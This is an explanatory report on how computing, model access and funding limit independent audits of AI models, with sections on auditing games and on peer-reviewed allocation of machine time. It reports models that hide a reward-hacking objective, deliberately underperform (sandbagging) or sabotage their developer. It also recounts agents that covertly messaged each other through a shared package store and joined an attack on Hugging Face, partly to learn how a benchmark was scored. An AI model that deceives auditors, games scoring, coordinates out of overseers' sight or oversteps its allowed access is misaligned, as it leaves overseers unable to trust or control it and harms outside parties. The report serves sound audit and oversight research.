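Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe. In most audits, running the audited model takes more computing than the probe does. Their study reflects that computing partly in the number of queries, because the model has to run for each one, and partly in the work of extracting activations. Running the roughly 21,000 lie-detection transcripts through the four models took only 2.4 GPU-hours, because the replies were short and came from an existing dataset.

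The finding that compute matters little for lie detection doesn't apply to an auditor who must pay for thousands of long agent runs, because each extra query then requires substantial extra computing. If each transcript came from a run costing $1.84, the average on the agent leaderboard, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 would cost about $5,300. In that case, access to a hidden layer could save computing.

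The audited models are also far smaller than frontier models. Each classifier in the first two tasks has 865 parameters, and the largest fairness probe is more than 200 times that size. The largest language model audited has 72 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Kimi K2. The experiment also leaves out training data, fine-tuning and choosing each question based on the last answer.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) varied something closer to computing in the ordinary sense. They asked GPT-6 Astra to audit small networks that predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage. The networks had learned from simulated patients, and most had a planted relationship for the auditor to find, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high.

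When Astra had to read the weights in its prompt without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when the tool could query the network's predictions but did not hold the weights.

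Queries could replace access here because the networks are small and have at most 20 inputs. A program can vary those inputs systematically and run the network repeatedly using almost no computing power. Nobody can search a language model's possible inputs that way.

Whether Astra attempted a task also depended on its instructions. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a flaw. With a longer instruction that told it to make reasonable assumptions and proceed, it declined none of 24. An evaluator who tried only the short instruction could have mistaken refusal for a lack of ability.

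### Auditing games

Researchers can test a whole audit with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025, the audited model had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The audited model added things to its answers that the program wrongly scored highly, and it concealed this objective when questioned.

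Four teams investigated, and three found the objective. The team that failed could use the model only through an interface, while the successful teams also had its weights and training data. This supports giving auditors more than interface access, but the evidence is limited because only one team lacked the weights and data. The game also can't show which of the two mattered more.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent with chat and tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. More computing thus roughly tripled the success rate, but only for agents that already had deep access, and Anthropic found that the internal tools and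 the data search were key to winning. The 42 percent may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed them on the game it used to score them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two methods that don't require access to the model's internals: having the model write the user's next message, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant. On the original model, these methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively, but on the replica both rates were close to zero. However, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features found one that was active when the model exploited an error. No teams audited the replica in a new game, so nobody knows whether this clue would have led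 them to the model's objective.

Both methods also need an interface that accepts raw text not divided into user and assistant turns. Customers who only have chat access can't use them, even though they count as black-box methods.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gives less support to internal tools. It tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58 percent.

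Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The investigator could not search the training data, which may partly explain why deeper access helped less than in the original game. It also used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it had a basic text-completion tool, it never used the tool. A more capable investigator might learn more from the model's internals.

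Auditors sometimes fail even with generous access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging). After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, the team classified one of the five correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly below the average for random guessing.

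Training brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the honest ones. A higher score after training therefore did not prove that a model had been hiding ability, and more chips would not have solved that problem.

Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that one person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not wrongly flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

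### What limits each kind of audit

An auditor can find the main limit on an audit by asking which shortage would still prevent an answer if every other resource were plentiful. The table applies this test to some common audit questions.

| Question for the auditor | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do a classifier's decisions differ between two groups? | Computing | The outputs contain the answer, and more queries make the estimate more precise |
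| Does a known kind of misconduct occur in one rollout out of 10,000? | Computing | Ruling it out takes about 30,000 clean rollouts |
| Can a model complete a long cyberattack? | Computing | Success rates were still rising at the highest token limits tested |
| Did the developer return the real answer to each query? | Access | The model's decisions alone may give no sign of a swap |
| Did training reward the model for subverting its developer? | Access | The evidence is in checkpoints, training data and records |
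| Does the company monitor every place where it uses the model? | Access | Queries to the model can't show this |
| Does a new model have an unfamiliar dangerous ability, if release is days away? | Time | Evaluators have to design, run and correct new tests |
| Is a model hiding what it can do? | Method | Auditors with internals and permission to train still misclassified most models |
| Does a model tell kinds of lie that auditors have no examples of? | Method | Detectors trained on known lies often fail on new ones |

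Computing, model access and queries overlap, and removing one limit can expose another. For example, an auditor who gains permission to read a model's activations then needs enough chips to run the model and extract them.

Evaluators can also appear to lack computing when they actually lack permission to send enough queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits on a public interface may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. If the limit is too low for 30,000 rollouts in the days available, more money won't help.

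More computing can make up for some lost time, because auditors can run separate rollouts in parallel. It speeds up designing and debugging a new test much less, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues argue for longer evaluations.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective. Their results suggest that regulators should be careful about setting fixed amounts, because ten times as many transcripts made up for the lack of access to a hidden layer in one language model, but thirty times as many were not enough in another.

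When auditors lack a good method for answering a question, extra computing may be more useful in research than in any single audit. The experiments on lies, hidden behaviours and sandbagging all used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat and extend the experiments without a developer's permission. The methods they develop may still fail on a frontier model, especially if its flaws arose on their own during training rather than being planted.

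## Computing supplied by the company being audited

As of late 2026, developers supply computing to outside evaluators in three main ways. Some evaluators get free credits for the interface that customers pay to use. Some get a temporary interface to a model that is not yet on sale. A few now work inside the company, on its machines.

### Free credits

Credits cover an evaluator's bill up to an agreed amount. METR accepts free credits from developers but takes no payment from them for its assessments. Companies were already giving it credits when it ran its first informal pre-release tests. An evaluator can't spend credits on salaries or rent, so credits are less of a temptation than a fee would be.

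Credits from the company being audited can still be worth a lot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. That is ten times the cost of the whole agent leaderboard, and few nonprofits could pay that much for each investigation.

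Credits can be spent only on what the developer sells, so they don't cover all of an evaluator's costs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one such cost in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy details of such flaws on the open market, where bidders include governments and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

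### A shared test interface

Before a release, the developer sets up a private endpoint, an address to which the evaluators' programs send requests. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, hacking, and planning laboratory experiments, and let the testers use their own methods.

The evaluators who spoke to Axios in July 2026 said that researchers often share a single endpoint with other testers and soon reach the limit on how much the whole group can send. Some also said that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

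A shared rate limit is a bigger problem when the testing window is short. Suppose an auditor needs 30,000 rollouts of 300,000 tokens each to rule out a rare behaviour, or nine billion tokens in all. If the endpoint accepts two million tokens a minute, the runs take a little over three days. If five testers share that limit equally, the runs take almost 16 days, by which time the model may be on sale. OpenAI initially gave Wijk and colleagues 40 million tokens a minute, enough to finish the same runs in less than four hours.

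Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited interfaces and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies give access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side".

### Working inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its first such team on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table sets out four of the five arrangements and omits the fifth, with Goodfire, which is a different sort of work.

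| Evaluator | Team and timing | What the team can reach | Payment and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | No fee; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and test results | OpenAI supplies tools and compute for the first stage |
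| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR's standard policy is to take no fee but accept credits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their written reasoning | No fee; OpenAI pays for compute |

METR's terms with Anthropic changed quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They had agreed to those terms before the October announcement. Under the new terms, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues in the risk department, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's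 *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The first result came out on 5 November, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

With access comparable to the risk team's, METR presumably avoids the rate limits that customers and pre-release testers face. It then competes with Anthropic's own researchers for machines, and Anthropic decides who gets them first.

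Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. It is in early talks with Hugging Face. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, enough for dozens of the most expensive audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. That much money could remove any shortage of computing, but one of the two firms providing it is the company being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund them.

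OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and Transluce has published the clearest account of how one works. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part. They can use a few models, run some of their own tests and tools on them, read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

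Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets readers see when a test was less thorough than the evaluator wanted, though it doesn't give the evaluator any more computing. If Transluce asks for 30,000 rollouts and gets 3,000, readers can work out that a clean result rules out a rate of one in a thousand but is only weak evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand.

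METR has more freedom at OpenAI, within set limits. OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, confine the first assessment to one training run but let METR set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments there, within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". METR can therefore choose which experiments to run, but together they can't use more resources than OpenAI has agreed to.

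Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's software to study the internals of OpenAI's models. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it should not count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

Mowshowitz thinks none of this amounts to the access that Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If Apollo Research is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance,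 it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

These complaints are about people and information. An embedded evaluator with all the chips it wanted would still miss a problem that employees discuss only on Slack.

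Tests run inside a developer are also hard for other teams to repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. A second team can check a result from an unreleased model only if the developer gives that team access and computing too.

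### The Hugging Face inquiry

The investigation that used $400,000 of credits is a useful case because computing was plentiful and OpenAI still set the boundaries.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but some, often those whose tasks were accidentally impossible, discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

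On 29 July two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
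7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

The first six closely resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigating incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement omitted three other questions from METR's earlier list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problem.

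The dates limited the inquiry as much as the questions did. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's formal window opened on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts that the researchers read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry covered neither, so the researchers could explain one attack in detail but could not tell whether it was unusual.

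OpenAI also selected the evidence. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they planned to spend two days on them. They reported the gaps to OpenAI, which invited them back for two more visits. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts it had found with a simple search for the message board's address. The researchers then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. This check persuaded them that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity in that period.

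An evaluator who depends on a developer for data can use the same kind of check elsewhere if there is a second record that the developer did not filter in the same way. Here, that record was the message board.

The researchers' rate limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Most transcripts were long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, one reading of all 1,300 would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The difference matters to a team that has only two days and wants to reread the whole collection with a new question each time it learns something.

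The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but at first its safety filters for hacking interfered with the work. OpenAI then let them use the model without those filters, and they describe this access as crucial. A donor could have paid for the tokens, but not for the transcripts, the higher limits or the model without those filters.

The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it also prevented the investigators from testing their explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions.

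The researchers had so much text to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More tokens would have produced more of this analysis without making it easier to check, so extra days might have helped more.

Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period, and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to make so much public. Both points are fair. The inquiry improved greatly because OpenAI kept agreeing to requests, and the researchers would have had no recourse if it had stopped.

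### The dependence argument

Critics of these arrangements argue that they give evaluators an incentive to go easy on developers, even without any threat. An evaluator will need access and computing for its next audit. Only the developer can give access to its unreleased models, and it can decline to do so again without giving a reason. The evaluator knows this when it chooses questions, decides how hard to press for data and words its findings. Small concessions at each point could soften a report even if every sentence in it is true.

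Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about this pressure. They write that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Even a reader who believes them may be unable to tell what an investigator without those worries would have written.

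A developer has more power over an auditor through access to its models than through computing credits. If OpenAI withdrew METR's credits, a foundation or government could replace them at list price, at least for models on sale. Nobody else could provide access to an unreleased model. Independent funding for computing would therefore reduce auditors' dependence on developers but not end it.

Evaluators' first reply is that they don't take the developer's money. Anthropic pays METR nothing, and IT之家 reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This removes the incentive to please a paying client, which has long troubled financial auditing, but evaluators can still depend on the developer for computing and office space. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to be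 financially and operationally independent, yet a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware can't operate there without the company's cooperation.

Transluce and Apollo Research have secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited their work, which Apollo considers an essential part of its agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to make such disclosure routine with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot, and all of SecureBio's assessments follow principles that expand on it.

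Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one. Those gaps look repairable. His more serious objection is that an evaluator may judge a company leniently in the hope of being invited back, which AEF-1 cannot prevent. A standard of this kind can show readers what access an evaluator had, but it can't oblige a developer to offer access again.

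**Shared minimum terms.** On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to meet five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
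- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms of access.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments.

The letter does not mention a computing budget. Its condition on access covers "systems, data, tools, and physical spaces", which might include computing, but an evaluator with a senior employee's login could still have to wait behind every product team for chips. The ban on retaliation would also be hard to enforce against a company that didn't renew an agreement, since the company could cite scarce capacity or a change of priorities.

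Embedding several organisations may limit the influence of any one friendly evaluator, but it may also make each evaluator easier to replace. A developer with four evaluators can drop the most critical one and still advertise that it has three.

The letter also asks companies to rely on evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If a large part of that work involves Anthropic's models, Accenture would probably not meet this condition.

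METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is some evidence against the view that embedded evaluators can only flatter their hosts, though one report does not settle the matter. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and NPR reports that the assessment's account of AI speeding up Anthropic's own research alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. An evaluator trying only to please its host would be unlikely to choose that subject.

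### Why developers set limits

Developers have real reasons to restrict outsiders, and some limits are easier to defend than others.

Security is the most persuasive reason for a company to supply the computing. Someone with deep access could leak a model's weights or reveal how to defeat its safeguards, so developers want to screen evaluators and have them work on company devices. Anthropic adds that some information is commercially sensitive, including how much computing it uses and how it trains its models. This complicates audits of computing itself, because an evaluator who reports exactly what a test cost to run may reveal the model's size or efficiency.

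Customers' conversations with the models are another problem, because people include medical and financial details without expecting an auditor to read them. Even the open letter, which calls for auditors to have a senior employee's level of access, makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last reason is scarce capacity. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it lacked the time and compute to reconstruct when each agent's actions occurred. The researchers estimated the times themselves, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so they could test their method. Capacity is presumably tightest just before a release, when the developer is preparing to serve a new model to customers and pre-release testers also need compute.

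Scarce computing capacity is a weak general reason for refusing evaluators, though. OpenAI raised one team's rate limit tenfold within three weeks of the team's request. It could also disclose how much capacity it had set aside for testers and how much of that they used, so that outsiders could judge any claim of scarcity.

None of these reasons justifies letting the developer choose the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. A developer knows where its evidence is weak and can help an auditor find the weaknesses, but it also has an interest in directing the auditor elsewhere.

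### A duty in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes some of this support a commitment. Its chapter on safety and security calls for evaluation teams to have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also calls for enough staff, and enough engineering support to catch software faults and mistaken refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. The crashing browsers and missing files that Kapoor and colleagues encountered show why engineering support matters, because a larger token budget would only have produced more broken runs.

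The duty applies to companies that have signed the chapter and provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires it to evaluate such models but sets no computing budget for evaluators.

The wording about resources is general enough to cover outsiders as well as a company's own staff. The code also expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. After release, signatories should normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Free access works much like a grant of credits.

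The commitments bind the company but don't entitle any particular evaluator to anything. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, but an evaluator that meets both criteria still has to wait for a developer to choose it.

The code also gives no figure for "adequate" computing. A developer could call a small budget adequate, and the code provides no outside panel to review an evaluator's request for a larger one.

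## Awarding machine time by peer-reviewed proposal

Outside panels already review proposals for time on telescopes and public supercomputers, but the European code has no such panel. A public body that used these panels for audits could choose the evaluators and set the size of their tests without asking the developer.

### A Webb proposal from call to award

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) awards time on the James Webb Space Telescope in yearly rounds called cycles. The call for Cycle 5 proposals opened on 1 August 2025 and closed on 15 October (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026).

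Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, each team submits a completed form and an attached PDF. The form specifies the targets and observations. The PDF makes the scientific case and must not reveal who wrote it. Applicants use an exposure-time calculator to work out how long the telescope must look at each target. In Cycle 5, STScI disqualified 75 of the 2,930 proposals for faults such as extra pages, altered margins and hints about the team.

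How a request was reviewed depended on its size. Reviewers working separately graded requests for 20 hours or less. Eighteen panels met online for four days and reviewed most requests for between 20 and 130 hours, while two executive committees judged the largest. Panel members first graded alone, then discussed the top 30 to 35 percent and graded those again.

Under STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, which sets the rules for Cycle 6, reviewers give each proposal three equally weighted grades: one for the work's value to its own narrow field, one for its value to other fields, and one for whether the plan is feasible and needs the Webb telescope. They must accept or reject each request as it stands, without cutting the hours.

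Each panel gets a pool of hours proportional to the hours its applicants requested, and recommends proposals in rank order until the pool runs out. STScI's director makes the final decision. In March 2026, 254 of the 2,855 valid proposals won. Instrument staff then checked the winning observations for technical problems and overlap with earlier ones. The observing year began on 1 July 2026, 11 months after the call opened.

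### An INCITE proposal

INCITE, a programme of the US Department of Energy, awards up to 60 percent of the time on two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. Researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry can apply, including those outside the United States. *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), from Oak Ridge's computing centre, OLCF, gives a deadline of 15 June 2026 for 2027 proposals.

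The programme measures time in node-hours, where a node is a server with several processors. A typical award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, for one to three years.

Applicants write a narrative of up to 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggests about four pages on why the research matters, six on its goals and five on the computing. The team has to link the node-hours it requests to dated milestones and include measurements of how its own software performs at scale. A team that has never used the machines can ask at any time of year for a small amount of "director's discretionary" time to make those measurements.

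Scientific panels then judge the merit of the work, while staff at the two centres judge whether the team is ready to use the machine. INCITE (2026) adds a panel on data and AI for projects that need one. The centres' managers choose the winners, based mainly on the panels' view of likely impact. Teams with multi-year awards must show each year that they have met their milestones.

For 2026, OLCF (2026) reports, 143 teams asked for more than 141 million node-hours in total, and 75 won awards.

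### How scarce the time is

INCITE received just under twice as many proposals as it accepted. Webb's oversubscription is far higher and has doubled from the nine to one that Physics Today reported in 2024. Cycle 5 applicants requested 99,782 hours and won 8,009, a ratio of about 12 to one. For Cycle 6, which closed on 1 October 2026, STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* reports 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, with 7,700 available, a ratio of 18 to one.

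These ratios overstate the number of separate projects that get no time, because a refused team can apply again the next year. Generative AI may also be making proposals easier to write. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn applicants that submitting more proposals does not improve their odds as it would in a lottery, and mention that the people who submitted the most in Cycle 5 apparently won nothing.

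### The same steps for an audit

An audit could go through the same steps, with changes at most of them.

| Step | Webb | INCITE | A possible version for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant submits | A form and an anonymous scientific case | A narrative, milestones and performance measurements | The claim to test, the access needed and the number of rollouts |
| Technical check | After the ranking | Alongside the scientific review | Before the ranking |
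| What the panel rewards | Impact within and beyond the field, and feasibility | Mainly impact | The harm if the claim is false, and the chance that the test would show it |
| Size of award | The full request or nothing | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | The full request or nothing |
| From call to first use | 11 months | Nearly nine months | Weeks |

The 3/*p* rule is an auditor's equivalent of the exposure-time calculator. To rule out a behavior that occurs at rate *p* or higher, an auditor needs about 3/*p* rollouts in which it never appears. A short pilot would show how much compute each rollout takes. INCITE asks for measurements from the exact software that the applicant will run, but a panel on audits would often have to accept figures from an earlier model, since the applicant can't yet use the new one.

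The technical check should come early because an undersized audit can mislead. An astronomer who asks for too little time usually gets an image that is obviously faint, but an auditor who runs too few rollouts will probably find no problems, which looks reassuring and proves little. Staff could catch that mistake with one line of arithmetic. They could also reject a plan to run a model on too few chips to hold its weights.

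Panels would also need to value a test that finds nothing. Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil, an astronomer who has won time on Hubble, told Physics Today that a proposal has to show the observation will matter whether or not it turns out as expected. An audit proposal should meet the same standard. If finding nothing would leave everyone as uncertain as before, the panel should award the machine time to another proposal.

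INCITE's awards are much too large for most audits. The program may treat a request as too small if it is below a fifth of the average award, or roughly 100,000 node-hours even at the bottom of its usual range. Running one eight-chip server for four weeks takes 672 node-hours. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model on 15 such servers for the same period takes 10,080. Applicants can argue for an exception, but a scheme for auditors would need to make many small awards.

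### Hidden names

Facilities have been changing peer review to make it fairer and to cope with the number of proposals. STScI began hiding applicants' names from reviewers for Hubble in 2018 and for Webb in 2021. Physics Today reports that gender bias in Hubble's awards then fell from about 5 percent to about 1 percent. Students led 12 percent of the winning Webb proposals in 2023, up from 1 or 2 percent before the change. These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have contributed, but reviewers also noticed that panels spent less time on who the applicants were and more on the science.

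Hiding applicants' names from reviewers could help a new evaluation group compete with METR or Apollo Research. But the field is small, so an experienced reviewer might recognise a team from its methods. Anonymity also hides facts that matter in an audit, such as whether the team can keep a dangerous result secure or has financial ties to the developer.

Webb's panels partly solve this by ranking proposals without seeing the applicants' names, then checking the expertise of the highest-ranked teams. A panel reviewing audit proposals could check security and conflicts of interest at that second stage.

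### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies for time agrees to review some of the other applications. ALMA, the array of radio dishes in Chile, tried this in 2019 and now uses it for all but its largest requests. The observatory would otherwise need about 150 reviewers, each reading around 100 proposals. The European Southern Observatory uses distributed review for about half of its 1,800 proposals a year.

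The evidence for distributed peer review comes mostly from surveys of applicants, who say they are satisfied and find junior scientists' comments at least as useful as senior scientists'. The surveys do not show whether the method picks better science. The people citing them run the observatories, and the method saves them a great deal of work. Meredith MacGregor, an astronomer at Johns Hopkins University, says she has "yet to meet someone who says distributed peer review is great". One clear loss is discussion, which sometimes reveals that a reviewer has misread a proposal. ALMA lets its reviewers revise their assessments after seeing the others', but they do so in only about 8 percent of cases.

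Webb still uses panels, but the number of proposals is pushing it toward the same change. Cycle 6 drew 3,639 proposals, and five assessments of each would total about 18,000. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* moves most requests for 20 to 50 hours to reviewers who don't meet, and warns applicants that they may have to review proposals in Cycle 7.

### Lotteries

Alison Hatt, a consultant who interviewed a dozen facility representatives for Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, recommends a partial lottery. Reviewers would accept the best proposals, reject the worst, and choose at random from the rest. When Physics Today spoke to Hatt in 2024, the facilities were considering the idea but had not adopted it.

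So the case for lotteries rests on argument rather than a trial. Reviewers can usually recognise an excellent proposal or a hopeless one, but their ranking of the middle is partly noise, and a draw at least treats those applicants equally. Webb's figures suggest that the middle is large. Its panels judged about a third of their proposals worth discussing, but only about one in 11 of all proposals won.

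A draw would also prevent friendly reviewers and lobbying developers from reliably deciding which of several sound audits went ahead, and a developer could not predict which one to prepare for. If a proposal to test, for example, whether a model helps with biological weapons addresses an important claim and has a good plan, the panel should still accept it outright, because leaving it to chance would be hard to defend.

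### Public computing for AI research

The UK, the United States and Canada already award AI computing through competitions that an evaluator might enter.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a publicly funded pool of computing for AI research. Its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which the government updated on 4 June 2026, requires each applicant to review up to five rival applications within three or four weeks. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own application. Reviewers give each application one to five stars, judging how well the project fits the call's priorities, how ambitious or novel it is, whether the team has used GPUs before and needs more of them, and how it will handle ethical issues.

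The guidance leaves each call to set its own priorities and does not specify who is eligible or how large or long awards should be. Safety evaluation is not among its criteria, so an evaluator's chances depend heavily on whether a call lists it as a priority. The criterion on past GPU use could also count against experienced evaluators, because a group that has tested frontier models for years through developers' interfaces may never have run a large job on chips of its own.

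The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot that pools machines and other resources from federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. The pilot's first call for proposals listed "testing, evaluating, verifying, and validating AI systems" first among its research aims, so evaluators fit its stated purpose well. Applicants had to submit a proposal of no more than three pages and were expected to finish their projects within six months.

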